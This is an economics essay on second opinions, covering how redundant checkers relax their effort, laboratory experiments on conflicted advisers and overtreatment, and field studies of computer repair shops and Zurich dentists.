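The allergy specialists are careful because they can lose a sale if another specialist disagrees. But many second opinions come from colleagues, such as two engineers who check the same drawing or two radiologists at one hospital who read the same scan. These checkers lose no business if a colleague disagrees, and they may rely on the colleague to catch what they miss.

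Suppose an engineering firm checks its drawings before sending them to the builders, and every drawing contains one serious error. An engineer can choose any probability *e* of catching the error, which takes effort worth 500*e*². Catching 40% of errors takes effort worth 80 per drawing, and catching 80% takes effort worth 320. An engineer who expects to lose an amount *X* for each missed error does best to set *e* at *X*/1,000. An engineer who works alone and loses a bonus of 800 whenever an error reaches the builders therefore catches 80% of errors and misses 20%.

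### Discipline and relaxation

Now suppose a reviewer looks at each drawing after the engineer and finds 60% of the errors that remain. If the engineer still loses the bonus only when an error reaches the builders, a missed error costs the engineer 320 on average (0.4 × 800). The relaxation effect is that the engineer then catches only 32% of errors, and 27% escape both people, more than when the engineer worked alone.

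If the firm also withholds the bonus when the reviewer finds the error, the engineer loses 800 for a miss either way. The engineer still catches 80% of errors, and only 8% get past both the engineer and the reviewer. Being corrected by a colleague might even be worse for the engineer than letting an error through. If it were as bad as losing 1,000, the engineer would catch 92%, more than when working alone. This increase in care is the discipline effect, and it occurs when a miss that a later checker finds is worse for the earlier checker than a miss that nobody finds.

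Penalizing the engineer for errors the reviewer finds matters most when missed errors would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose the builders notice only one error in four. An engineer working alone then loses an average of 200 per missed error and catches 20% of errors. If the firm adds the reviewer and deducts 800 for each error the reviewer finds, the engineer loses an average of 560 per missed error and catches 56%. The share of errors that reach the builders falls from 80% to 18%.

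### When everyone shares the loss

The reviewer may also be less careful, knowing that the engineer has already checked. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) is the standard analysis of this problem. It covers groups whose joint result is visible but whose members' individual efforts are not.

To apply the idea to the drawings, suppose *n* engineers check each one separately, and all of them lose 800 if the error gets past everybody. Each then chooses

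*e* = *A*(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

where *A* is the strength of the incentive, here 800/1,000 = 0.8. The rest of the right side is the chance that all the other engineers miss the error, which is the only case in which one engineer's care makes a difference. With two engineers, each catches 44% of errors. A miss then reaches the builders 56% of the time and costs 444 on average, just enough to make catching 44% worthwhile.

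| Engineers | Errors each one misses (loss of 800) | Errors that escape everyone (loss of 800) | Errors that escape everyone (loss of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 31% | 51% |
| 3 | 66% | 28% | 45% |
| 4 | 71% | 26% | 40% |
| 8 | 81% | 19% | 30% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how real engineers behave. If two engineers were each as careful as one working alone, 4% of errors would escape. Instead, 31% do, and the firm needs eight engineers to do better than with one.

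A second engineer makes the total worse when 1/(1 + *A*)² is greater than 1 − *A*, which happens when *A* exceeds about 0.62. A strongly motivated engineer leaves few errors for a colleague to find and can become much less careful when a colleague is added. At a loss of 400, a lone engineer misses most errors, so the second engineer catches more errors than the first lets through by being less careful.

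*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) proves a more general version, in which every member of a team suffers if an error escapes them all. Each member's own miss rate always rises with the size of the team. Whether the team's miss rate falls depends on how much effort people save by being slightly less careful. If they save a lot, they relax only slightly and the extra member helps. Under Cheng's condition, with the engineers' cost of effort, enlarging the team starts to help once each member misses more than half the errors. This is why the total in the table falls after the second engineer.

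Some relaxation is sensible, because two people who both check as hard as they can mostly duplicate each other's work. Suppose an escaped error does 800 of harm in all. With one engineer, the average harm is 160 and the effort costs 320, a total of 480. With two, the average harm rises to 247, but their combined effort costs only 198, so the total falls to 444. But the people who check a drawing rarely bear all the harm from a mistake in it. If an escaped error did 10,000 of harm and each engineer still lost only 800, adding the second engineer would raise the total from 2,320 to about 3,280.

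The firm makes things worse if it divides a fixed penalty among the engineers. When two of them split the 800, each risks losing 400, and 51% of errors escape. Holmström proved that if a team shares out exactly what it produces, no sharing rule can lead all its members to make the efficient effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why. Anyone who slacks must lose enough to regret it, but since nobody knows who slacked, everyone must lose that much. These losses add up to more than the fall in output, so the team cannot impose them by dividing what is left.

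An outsider who keeps the difference, such as an owner who pays bonuses only if the team reaches its target, can solve Holmström's problem. The engineering firm does something like this when it takes 800 from each of two engineers for one error. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that such penalties do not generally secure the best effort from people who dislike risk. The penalties also leave the engineers with a reason to relax, since each loses nothing when a colleague catches the error.

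### Guards at nuclear plants

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure, partly because of "social shirking", in which people become less reliable because they believe others will do the work. People in an organization know who else is on duty, he points out, unlike backup parts in a machine, which are usually unaware of each other (the passage is reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*). Engineers' formulas for redundancy therefore overstate what extra people add.

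He gave two other reasons that do not depend on laziness. An added component can disable all the rest, as when one jet engine catches fire and destroys the others, or when one guard works for the attackers. People who feel safer may also take more risks.

How much shirking matters depends heavily on how strong it is assumed to be. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) describes an example from Sagan in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If guards succeed or fail independently, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. He considered this more plausible because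 many facilities have large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not think the guards are useless. No public data showed which assumption was right.

Bunn also gave two reasons why having more guards can make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that no one can betray the plant alone. These benefits don't apply in the engineers' example, because catching an error takes no courage and one person can do it.

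That difference is behind another objection, made by Apostolakis (2004) in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, which considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, Apostolakis doubted that each guard could do the job alone. Two engineers are redundant if either can find the error, but two guards facing ten attackers are not redundant, because neither could stop the attackers alone. The shared-loss model therefore fits checking better than it fits nuclear security, the case that made the argument well known.

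Ghaffarzadegan simulated a plant whose managers keep hiring guards until they feel it is secure. Shirking alone made the guard force wasteful but did not stop the plant from reaching the desired security. Shirking did more damage when combined with infiltration, because the managers hired more guards to make up for it and so let in more infiltrators. The first result depends on the assumption that guards never lose more than 45% of their effectiveness, so hiring enough of them always makes up for shirking. Under the same assumptions, a plant that started with the right number of guards and added 20% would have a force 16% weaker than before.

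Real examples are hard to interpret. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspected that the reviewers missed the problem partly because there were so many of them. But even careful reviewers would have missed it if they had all relied on the same wrong drawing, and in that case having fewer reviewers would not have helped.

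### Making each checker answer for a miss

The simplest remedy is to trace each missed error to the person who missed it. If two engineers each lose 800 for every error they miss, even when the other finds it, each catches 80% of errors and only 4% escape both. The firm has to record what each engineer finds before the two compare notes. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) states the underlying principle that additional evidence improves an incentive contract if and only if it reveals more about what the person did. Pay should therefore also depend on evidence that arrives late, such as an error discovered when the building is half finished.

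Separate records help even if the firm can only divide a fixed sum among the checkers. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that the firm can usually still get efficient effort if it can measure enough distinct results. When each person chooses one kind of effort, two measures are enough for a team of three or more, but a team of two needs three measures.

Tracing missed errors to individual checkers has side effects. An engineer who likes a colleague can correct a drawing without recording that the colleague missed the error. Since January 2017, American audit reports have had to name the partner in charge. Basu and Shekhar (2017), in *What's in a Name?*, find a tension between the named partner's stronger concern for an individual reputation and the incentive to monitor that comes with a shared reputation. Deng, Kim and Ye, in *Audit Partner Identification*, argue that naming partners may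 prevent shirking but can also distort which partner works for which client, and so lower audit quality.

A firm that cannot wait for real errors to surface can plant errors of its own. Suppose one drawing in five contains a planted error instead of a real one, and the firm gives each of the two engineers a separate copy, so it knows who missed the error. If missing a planted error costs an engineer 800, the share of real errors that both engineers miss falls only from 31% to 26%, because planted errors are rare. If it costs 3,200, the share falls to about 5%.

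The engineers must not be able to recognize the planted errors. Mock attacks on nuclear plants have a similar problem. Bunn recommended using them to study how the size of a guard force affects its performance, but he noted that guards know when an exercise is taking place, which probably reduces shirking that day.

Hiding whether a later check will follow is less reliable. Suppose the firm sends only half the drawings to the same reviewer, who finds 60% of the remaining errors, and the engineer loses 800 only when an error reaches the builders. If the engineer can't tell which drawings will be reviewed, the engineer catches 56% of errors in both halves. In the reviewed drawings, 18% of errors then escape, down from 27% when the engineer knew about the review. But in the others 44% escape, up from 20%. The average rises from 24% to 31% because the engineer can no longer take more care over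 the drawings that won't be reviewed.

Keeping secret which drawings will be reviewed works better when the review gives the engineer a reason to be careful. If builders notice only one error in four and the firm deducts 800 for each error the reviewer finds, an engineer who knows which drawings will be reviewed takes care over those and neglects the rest. When the firm hides the choice, the engineer spreads care more evenly, and the average share of errors that reach the builders falls from 49% to 43%.

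### Why a rival's check works differently

In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market, an expert who guesses at a diagnosis can lose income when the customer gets a second opinion, even if no one keeps records. More checking by customers therefore gives experts more reason to put in effort. An engineer, however, keeps the bonus when a colleague catches an error, so more checking by colleagues gives the engineer less reason to put in effort.

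This depends on the expert having a sale to lose. Two salaried radiologists who read the same scan earn the same whether or not they agree, and both may suffer if they both miss a tumour and the patient sues the hospital. If the hospital keeps no record of which of them missed what, they have the same incentives as the engineers, even though the patient has had two opinions.

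## Laboratory experiments on second opinions

In a real garage, the mechanic is often the only one who knows whether a car needed a new cooler, so lies are hard to count. In a laboratory market, the experimenter decides what each customer needs and can compare every recommendation with that need. The experimenter can also change one condition, such as the cost of a second visit, and see how experts and customers respond.

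### Overtreatment at high and low search costs

Mimra and colleagues used laboratory markets to study overtreatment by experts who both diagnosed and treated the problem. In some markets, customers could pay for a second opinion, at either a high or a low search cost. In others, they had to rely on one expert.

Overtreatment fell significantly when customers could get a second opinion. When search became cheaper, customers got significantly more second opinions, but overtreatment did not fall any further. The market became more efficient only when search costs were low, because only then did the reduction in unnecessary treatment save more than the second opinions cost. (In a 2014 working paper, Mimra and colleagues had reported the gain in efficiency without this condition.)

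A hypothetical example shows how these results fit together. Suppose overtreatment wastes an average of 12 per customer without second opinions and 6 with them, whatever a visit costs. If a visit costs 10 and 60% of customers make a second one, the average customer spends 6 on second visits, which cancels the saving. If a visit costs 5 and 80% make a second one, the average customer spends 4, and the market gains 2 per customer. The gain comes entirely from cheaper visits, since experts are equally honest at either price.

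The effect of cheaper search on efficiency therefore depends on why it is cheaper. A subsidy could raise the number of second opinions and still make the market less efficient. If an insurer pays half the cost of each second opinion, the visit costs the patient 5 but still uses 10 worth of the doctor's and patient's time. With 80% of patients making a second visit, search would use 8 per patient to save 6.

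The fall in overtreatment when second opinions became available agrees with the fixed-price model. The effect of cheaper search is harder to reconcile with the model. In the laptop example, lowering the cost of a visit from 6 to 3 makes both lying and second opinions rarer in the equilibrium with little lying, where the share of customers who get a second opinion falls from 30% to 27%. It makes both more common in the equilibrium with frequent lying, where that share rises from 72% to 86%. The laptop shops overcharge rather than overtreat, but the changes would go in the same direction if they overtreated.

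An increase in second opinions without a fall in overtreatment looks more like the equilibrium in which lying is common, but that equilibrium is probably unstable. The participants may instead not have mixed their strategies as the theory requires. In a mixed equilibrium, the cost of search affects customers' behaviour only by changing how often experts lie. But real customers are likely to visit more experts just because each visit is cheaper.

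Experts should then have become more honest, since a lie was more likely to lose them the sale. They may have been slow to notice this, because each expert sees only a few customers accept or leave. Or some experts may have overtreated whenever they could and others never, so a moderate change in that risk changed few decisions. In either case, making second opinions available could affect experts more than changing how often customers use them.

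### Research before the visit

Experts can also fail customers by making too little effort, and customers can guard against this by researching the problem before seeing an expert. Agarwal and colleagues compared this strategy with second opinions in experiments with 244 participants. Experts could make a costly effort to find out what the customer needed, and customers could not observe whether they had. In the baseline market, customers had no other information. In another, they could pay to research the problem before the visit, and in a third, they could pay for a second opinion after the diagnosis.

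Research before the visit led experts to put in more effort and made the market more efficient than either second opinions or the baseline did. Customers also preferred research to second opinions. Agarwal and colleagues report that cheaper research made the market even more efficient.

This result could have gone the other way, because customers who research in advance pay even if the diagnosis turns out to need no checking, whereas those who wait can first hear what the expert recommends. Customers misreading second opinions does not seem to explain it, since participants in both markets made good use of the information they had bought.

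The allergy example suggests an explanation. Suppose patients can keep a diary that narrows the possible causes of their rash to a handful of substances. A specialist who guesses will almost always name something that isn't on the list, and so lose the sale. A specialist who tests carefully will name something on the list and earn the full markup. If a share *s* of visitors have kept diaries and the markup is *m*, specialists will make the effort as long as it costs less than

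*s* × *m*

Specialists test carefully when doing so costs less than a certain limit. This limit is half as high with second opinions as with diaries, because two careful specialists compete for each sale. For example, at a markup of 100, the limit is 40 if 40% of visitors have diaries, but 20 if the same share instead wait for two matching opinions before buying.

A diary is also equally informative no matter how careless the specialists are. Patients most need a check when specialists are likely to guess, but a second opinion then gives them little information because the second specialist is probably guessing too.

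The advantage depends on how much customers can learn on their own. An experimenter can sell participants reliable information, but few car owners can research a fault inside a gearbox. A patient who misunderstands a medical website may reject a correct diagnosis, and specialists who expect this have less reason to test carefully.

Two published abstracts of the study differ on whether the experts also sold the treatment. One describes experts who provide both the diagnosis and the service, and the other describes a market with "a separation of diagnosis and treatment". Both report that effort and efficiency were highest with research before the visit, but the results are relevant to fraud only if the experts also sold the treatment.

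### Advisers who know about the second opinion

Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, studied how the prospect of a second opinion affects the first. In four online experiments, advisers who could profit from misleading their advisees gave advice on how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled. The correct number was 301. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the correct number.

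In the first two experiments, the first adviser knew the correct number of dots but had a conflict of interest. This adviser earned $5 if the advisee overestimated by up to 99 dots, and $10 if the advisee overestimated by 100 or more. A second adviser saw the whole grid but did not know the correct number, and earned $5 if the advisee was accurate. Advisees knew how their advisers were paid.

The first experiment had 146 first advisers, each with one advisee. In 98 of these pairs the advisee also received a second opinion, but only 47 of those first advisers knew about it. The second experiment had 268 new pairs. Some advisees got a second opinion for free, others could buy one for $2, and the rest had only one adviser.

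| Experiment | What the first adviser knew | Average exaggeration | First advisers who exaggerated by 10 dots or more | Advisees within 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Of no second adviser (there was none) | 120 dots | 46% | 29% |
| 1 | Of no second adviser (there was one) | 92 dots | 55% | 47% |
| 1 | The advisee would get a free second opinion | 173 dots | 79% | 49% |
| 2 | Of no second adviser (there was none) | 112 dots | 54% | 22% |
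| 2 | The advisee could buy a second opinion | 173 dots | 63% | 40% |
| 2 | The advisee would get a free second opinion | 183 dots | 75% | 44% |

Advisers who knew about the second opinion exaggerated more. The averages are imprecise because advice varied widely and the groups were small. In the first experiment, average exaggeration differed by 28 dots even between two groups that both knew of no second adviser. Pooled, those two groups exaggerated by an average of 105 dots, 68 fewer than the advisers who did know. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. The gap appeared again in the second experiment, even when advisers did not know whether the advisee would buy the second opinion, which makes the finding more convincing.

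The engineers in the earlier example saved effort by being less careful when they expected a colleague to check their work. These advisers already knew the correct number, so they had no effort to save. They also had no sale to lose to the second adviser, unlike the experts in Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market.

Sah and Loewenstein think advisers used the second opinion as an excuse to act selfishly. An adviser may feel less responsible for an advisee who can get help elsewhere, or may take a request for a second opinion as a sign of distrust and treat the relationship as purely commercial. In both experiments, advisers who knew that the advisee would get a free second opinion admitted to acting more selfishly. In the second experiment, they also rated exaggeration as less unethical, at 3.16 on a scale where 5 means "very ethical", compared with 2.80 among advisers with no second adviser.

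This evidence for the excuse is weaker than the evidence for the exaggeration. The measure of selfishness averaged five answers, including whether advisers had exaggerated and whether their advice was honest, so it partly measures the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The ethical rating avoids this problem. But when the advisee had to pay for the second opinion, the rating hardly rose, even though advisers exaggerated almost as much as when the opinion was free.

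Advisers may instead have been trying to offset the second opinion. An advisee who also hears an honest estimate gives less weight to the first adviser's, so the first adviser must exaggerate more to push the final estimate 100 dots too high. Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment is relevant to this explanation.

### A better or cheaper second adviser

In the third experiment, with 215 first advisers, every advisee could buy a second opinion. It cost either 50 cents or $3. The second adviser either knew the correct number or had seen the grid for only 10 seconds. The first adviser knew the price and quality of the second opinion.

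| Second adviser | Price | First adviser's average exaggeration | Advisees who bought the second opinion | Advisees within 10 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the correct number | $0.50 | 70 dots | 79% | 80% |
| Knew the correct number | $3.00 | 115 dots | 48% | 46% |
| Saw the grid for 10 seconds | $0.50 | 142 dots | 53% | 16% |
| Saw the grid for 10 seconds | $3.00 | 157 dots | 18% | 9% |

First advisers exaggerated about half as much when the second opinion was both cheap and certain to be right as in the other three groups combined. Quality mattered more than price. On average, a well-informed second adviser reduced the exaggeration by 59 dots, while a low price reduced it by 32, a reduction that could easily be due to chance.

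Because a second opinion was always available, the experiment can't show whether its availability made advisers exaggerate less. Sah and Loewenstein informally compare the 70 dots with the 120 and 112 in the earlier experiments, where some advisers had no second adviser to consider. The comparison suggests that a cheap, well-informed second adviser improves the first opinion and a poorly informed one makes it worse, but only an experiment that included all these cases could confirm this.

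Advisers exaggerated least when the second opinion was cheap and accurate, probably because they did not want the second adviser to expose them. Sah and Loewenstein argue that advisers were therefore not trying to offset the second opinion. If they had been, they would have exaggerated most in this case, because the second opinion was most likely to influence the advisee.

However, exaggeration can offset a second opinion only if the advisee still listens to the first adviser. Advisees who paid 50 cents for the correct number practically ignored the first adviser, while those who bought a poorly informed opinion gave some weight to both. An adviser who mildly dislikes lying might therefore lie only when it had a reasonable chance of swaying the advisee. This explanation fits the results about as well as fear of exposure does.

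The reason matters when deciding whether to keep second opinions confidential. Sah and Loewenstein note that confidentiality could encourage people to seek second opinions without fear of insulting the first adviser, and could give that adviser less of an excuse for biased advice. But it could also remove the adviser's fear of being exposed.

### The prospect of repeat business

The fourth experiment had 632 first advisers and a milder conflict of interest. Advisers earned $5 if the advisee was accurate and $8 if the advisee overestimated by 100 dots or more. No adviser knew the correct number this time. Some expected only one round, and the others knew there might be more and that the advisee could switch advisers after each one.

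With only one round, advisers overstated the number by an average of 46 dots when they were the only adviser and 70 when they knew of a second. With the prospect of more rounds, the averages were 37 and 31. Not all of this overstatement was deliberate, since the second advisers, who had no reason to exaggerate, also overestimated by about 18 dots.

The possibility of more rounds clearly reduced exaggeration among advisers who knew of a second adviser, but not among those who were alone. We would expect this from Fong and colleagues' model of reputation, but the evidence is only suggestive because the difference between the two effects was not quite statistically significant.

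The experiment also gives weaker support to the finding that second opinions increase exaggeration. Averaged over all advisers, a second opinion had no significant effect. It increased exaggeration only when there was a single round, and even that result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. A modest reward for accurate advice and the chance of repeat business may be enough to prevent the problem.

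### Whether the second opinion was still worth having

Advisees generally did better with a second opinion, even when it made the first one worse. In the first experiment, they were about equally accurate whether or not the first adviser knew about the second opinion. In the fourth, a second opinion raised the share of accurate advisees from 22% to 41%. The prospect of repeat business made the first advisers more honest but did not make advisees significantly more accurate, so advisees benefited mainly from hearing the second opinion.

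Whether a second opinion was worth buying depended on its price and quality. In the second experiment, 48% of advisees who bought one were accurate, compared with 20% of those who declined. A 28-point increase in the chance of earning $5 is worth about $1.42, less than the $2 price. In the third, advisees who paid 50 cents for a well-informed opinion ended up with $4.66 on average, compared with $2.17 for those who declined. Those who paid $3 for a poorly informed opinion ended up with $0.50 on average, compared with $3.43 for those who declined. Advisees chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways.

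Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the worst case may be when a second opinion is available but the advisee doesn't get it, because the first adviser exaggerates more and nobody corrects the advice. In search models, customers who check protect those who don't, because an expert cannot tell who will check and a lie may lose the sale. The advisers in the first two experiments lost no sale when the advisee checked, so this protection was missing.

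Their data do not show whether this happens. In the second experiment, 20% of the 25 advisees who declined the second opinion were accurate, compared with 22% of those who had no second opinion available. With only 25 people, a harmful effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What a laboratory leaves out

These experiments isolate the effects of incentives, but they leave out much of what experts do. A mechanic has to find the fault before deciding whether to lie about it, and some mechanics are better at finding faults than others. In Sah and Loewenstein's first two experiments, the first adviser received the correct answer in advance. The experiments therefore cannot show how often a second opinion corrects an honest mistake by a real mechanic or doctor.

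Differences in skill can also give experts motives that are absent from simpler experiments. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) describes an online experiment in which experts of high and low ability could invest in an algorithm to support their diagnoses. High-ability experts were significantly less likely to invest, which fits a model in which working without the algorithm distinguishes them from low-ability experts. The algorithm had no effect on honesty. The experiment did not test second opinions, but skilled professionals might avoid consulting a colleague for the same reason.

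Professional norms are also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. An adviser who exaggerates the number of dots breaks no code of conduct and doesn't risk losing a licence, so laboratory advisers may be less honest than doctors or lawyers. But these advisers could gain at most $10, while a surgeon may gain thousands from an unnecessary operation. Sah and Loewenstein point out that real advisers may also find it easier to justify biased advice, because real cases are more complicated. It is therefore unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate the problem.

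Patients who have seen the same doctor for years may seek second opinions less often, because they trust the doctor or fear causing offence. The advisees were dealing with strangers online, but those who trusted the first adviser more were still less likely to buy a second opinion, although the advice they had received was no better. Trust in a familiar doctor could likewise discourage checking, whether or not the doctor deserves it.

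Laboratory experiments also cannot show how an experienced seller will react to a customer who already has another expert's opinion. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues tested this with real computer repairs and found that showing the seller a second opinion did not make repairs more successful or lower their average price.

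## Field experiments and medical records

In *On the value of second opinions* (Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2021), seven undercover customers took broken desktop computers to 103 repair shops in Berlin, Bonn, Cologne and Munich. Each computer was worth about 750 euros and would not start because the researchers had ruined two memory modules with excess voltage, but it was otherwise in perfect condition. The researchers' IT department thought an expert should find the fault in less than ten minutes.

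At 33 shops, the customer said only that he had bought the computer used and that it did not start, and asked for a repair. At 35 others, he added that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, which was correct, and that he wanted a second opinion. At the remaining 35, he said the other shop had called the hardware problem irreparable, which was wrong. The customers always left before the shop gave a diagnosis, to make cheating easier. Bindra and colleagues later excluded two shops that repaired only software.

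| Earlier diagnosis the customer mentioned | Shops | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 76% | €189 |
| A hardware problem | 34 | 68% | €212 |
| An irreparable hardware problem | 34 | 79% | €242 |
| Either of the two | 68 | 74% | €228 |

The differences in success rates were not statistically significant. Customers who mentioned an earlier diagnosis paid about 20% more on average, a significant difference. Of the two diagnoses, only the wrong one raised the price significantly on its own.

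About a quarter of the shops failed to repair the computer. Bindra and colleagues attribute this to a lack of skill, since almost anyone can open a repair shop with little or no training. If they are right, the prospect of being contradicted could not have improved these repairs much, because a shop that cannot find the fault is not hiding a correct diagnosis.

### Why the price rose

One of two explanations Bindra and colleagues offer is that shops, like those in the laptop example, expect a customer on a second visit to accept whatever they recommend. If so, the customers should not have revealed that they were on a second visit.

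If this explanation is right, prices should be higher whichever diagnosis the customer mentions. The average price was higher in both groups, but by only 23 euros when the customer mentioned the correct diagnosis and by 54 euros when the customer mentioned the wrong one. This difference is only weak evidence against the explanation, because each average comes from fewer than 30 repairs and Bindra and colleagues do not report a test of the difference between the two groups.

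The other explanation is that a customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis seems inexperienced, and so easy to cheat. This fits the larger rise after the wrong diagnosis, and sellers in other markets treat ignorant customers worse. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment with 348 taxi rides in Athens, in which drivers took longer detours with passengers who said they did not know the city. The drivers also overcharged 23% of foreigners, but only 6% of Greek passengers.

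But the computer customers were repeating another shop's wrong diagnosis, not their own, and they doubted it enough to ask someone else. Customers who mentioned no diagnosis hardly seemed like experts either.

The price rise could have other explanations. A shop that heard the word "irreparable" knew that its rival had made no competing offer, so the customer's alternative to paying 242 euros might be to scrap a 750-euro computer. A shop may also have spent longer on a machine that a rival had given up on, and honestly billed for the time. Total prices cannot distinguish these cases from fraud. The visits without an earlier diagnosis also took place first, so if memory had become more expensive in the meantime, part of the rise would be unrelated to second opinions.

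Neither diagnosis named a part or a price, so a shop could exaggerate without contradicting even the correct one. A customer who said that another shop would replace the memory for 150 euros would have seemed better informed and given the shop an offer to beat. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how shops treat customers with a detailed quote.

### A patient who needed no filling

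*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) studied a patient who hinted that he would get a second opinion, whereas the customers in the computer study revealed one they already had. The researchers sent the same man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had shallow decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Under the Swiss guidelines it should not be filled, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. He brought the same X-ray to every visit so that all the dentists had the same information.

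On half the visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded the X-ray, out of curiosity, to a website where dentists give free advice, and had not yet had a reply. Gottschalk and colleagues also varied how wealthy he looked, with an expensive suit and watch on some visits and cheap clothes and an old backpack on others. They counted any recommendation of a filling as overtreatment.

| Patient's appearance | Overtreatment without the hint | Overtreatment with the hint |
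|---|---|---|
| Less wealthy | 17 of 45 (38%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Wealthier | 9 of 45 (20%) | 12 of 45 (27%) |
| Both | 26 of 90 (29%) | 24 of 90 (27%) |

The overall difference of two percentage points is far too small to distinguish from chance. Overtreatment fell for the patient who looked less wealthy and rose for the one who looked wealthier, but neither change was significant.

The hint may have raised the bill for the examination. With the hint, 18 of 90 dentists charged for diagnostic services that the case did not need, compared with 9 of 90 without it. This difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the prospect of a second opinion saved money. Most of the additional items were for more time with the patient, so some dentists may have spent longer explaining their advice because they expected someone to question it.

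The dentists had little to fear from the website because it offered advice but no treatment, so it could not take the patient away as a rival practice could. Gottschalk and colleagues also suggest that the dentists may have expected to be able to justify their recommendation whatever the website advised.

Some dentists may have honestly believed that the tooth needed a filling, in which case a hint would not have changed their minds. Gottschalk and colleagues cannot rule this out, although their four advisers thought the case left hardly any room for error. Honest mistakes alone would not explain why, without the hint, dentists recommended fillings to the less wealthy-looking patient almost twice as often. They also would not easily explain why dentists who recommended fillings could offer an appointment sooner, after 6.2 working days on average compared with 9.8 for the others. This difference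 fits the idea that experts with spare time recommend unnecessary work.

A second opinion could still have been worth buying. Gottschalk and colleagues apply the same condition as for the laptop owners, using an overtreatment rate of 28%, an average cost of 535 Swiss francs for the unnecessary fillings and a price of 93 francs for another examination. On these figures, a patient who has been told to have a filling should get a second opinion if the chance of needing a filling was below 47% before the first visit. The limit falls to 32% if the time and trouble of the second visit are valued at another 50 francs.

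The patient could learn even more by asking which tooth needs the filling. Each dentist who recommended fillings proposed between one and six, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. Two of them might therefore agree that the patient needed a filling but disagree about which tooth.

### Why the laboratory result was different

Overtreatment fell in Mimra and colleagues' laboratory markets when customers could get second opinions. Bindra and colleagues think the field results cast doubt on the laboratory finding that second opinions make markets more efficient. But the laboratory experiment compared markets where second opinions were possible with markets where they weren't, while the field experiments measured only the effect of a customer mentioning the possibility. Dentists in Zurich and repair shops in Munich already know that customers can go elsewhere, so any restraint this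 causes is present whether or not the customer mentions it.

The dentists' behaviour is consistent with a more closely comparable laboratory finding, that making second opinions cheaper did not reduce overtreatment any further. Going from no second opinions to some may matter most, but neither field experiment can show this because neither included a market without second opinions.

The field experiments were also small for the effects they were meant to detect. At the 95% confidence level, the dental results are compatible with the hint cutting overtreatment by half or increasing it by more than a third. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in overtreatment from 29% to 20% would have required the patient to visit about 350 dentists with the hint and 350 without it, in a canton with only 865. Similarly, mentioning an earlier diagnosis could have lowered the success rate of computer repairs by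 20 percentage points or raised it by 16. These results are weak evidence that second opinions have no effect. The rise in computer prices is stronger evidence that mentioning a second opinion doesn't get the customer a discount.

Even a much larger experiment of this kind would still measure how a seller responds to one unusual customer. A dentist who routinely fills shallow decay has formed that habit over many patients and may not reconsider it because one of them checks. If most patients began to upload their X-rays, the same dentist might lose filling work every week and have a reason to change. The search models describe this situation, in which every seller adjusts to how often customers in general check.

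Comparisons between local markets come closer to this, but their results are mixed. Rasch and Waibel studied German car repairs and found that corporate garages had less incentive to overcharge where they faced more competition. They argue that having more garages nearby makes a second opinion easier to get, which makes each garage more cautious. Gottschalk and colleagues found no significant relation between overtreatment and the number of dentists nearby. Neither comparison isolates the effect of second opinions, because areas with many garages or dentists may also differ from other areas in prices, customers and other ways.

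### What disagreement between doctors measures

Medical records cover far more second opinions than any experiment, but they mostly show how often two doctors disagree. Sarvary reproduces figures from the company Owens-Illinois, first published in *Business Week* in 1985, on mandatory second opinions before surgery. The second doctor opposed 76 of 435 proposed operations, or 17%. The rate varied widely, from 11 of 29 back operations and 16 of 58 knee operations to 3 of 52 cataract operations and 2 of 39 hernia operations.

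Second doctors sometimes oppose necessary operations, so the share they oppose, 17% in the Owens-Illinois figures, can overstate the share that are unnecessary. Suppose that 10 of every 100 proposed operations are unnecessary and the second doctor judges nine cases in ten correctly. The second doctor will then oppose nine of the unnecessary operations and nine of the 90 necessary ones. Half of these 18 objections are mistaken, although the total is close to the Owens-Illinois rate.

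Deterrence is even harder to measure from the records. Suppose surgeons would propose 100 operations if nobody checked, 30 of them unnecessary, and that they drop 20 of the unnecessary ones if they know a colleague will review every proposal. If the second doctor never makes a mistake, the records will show 80 proposals and 10 objections, but not the 20 operations that the programme prevented. A low rate of disagreement could therefore mean that surgeons were honest all along, that the prospect of a check made them honest, or that the second doctors approved whatever they saw.

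To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare how many operations surgeons propose for similar patients with and without the programme. Public and private insurers in America have run such programmes since 1972, but *Cost and value of second surgical opinion programs*, a critical review of the literature, found that every study lacked at least one important element, such as a suitable control group or a full measure of costs and outcomes.

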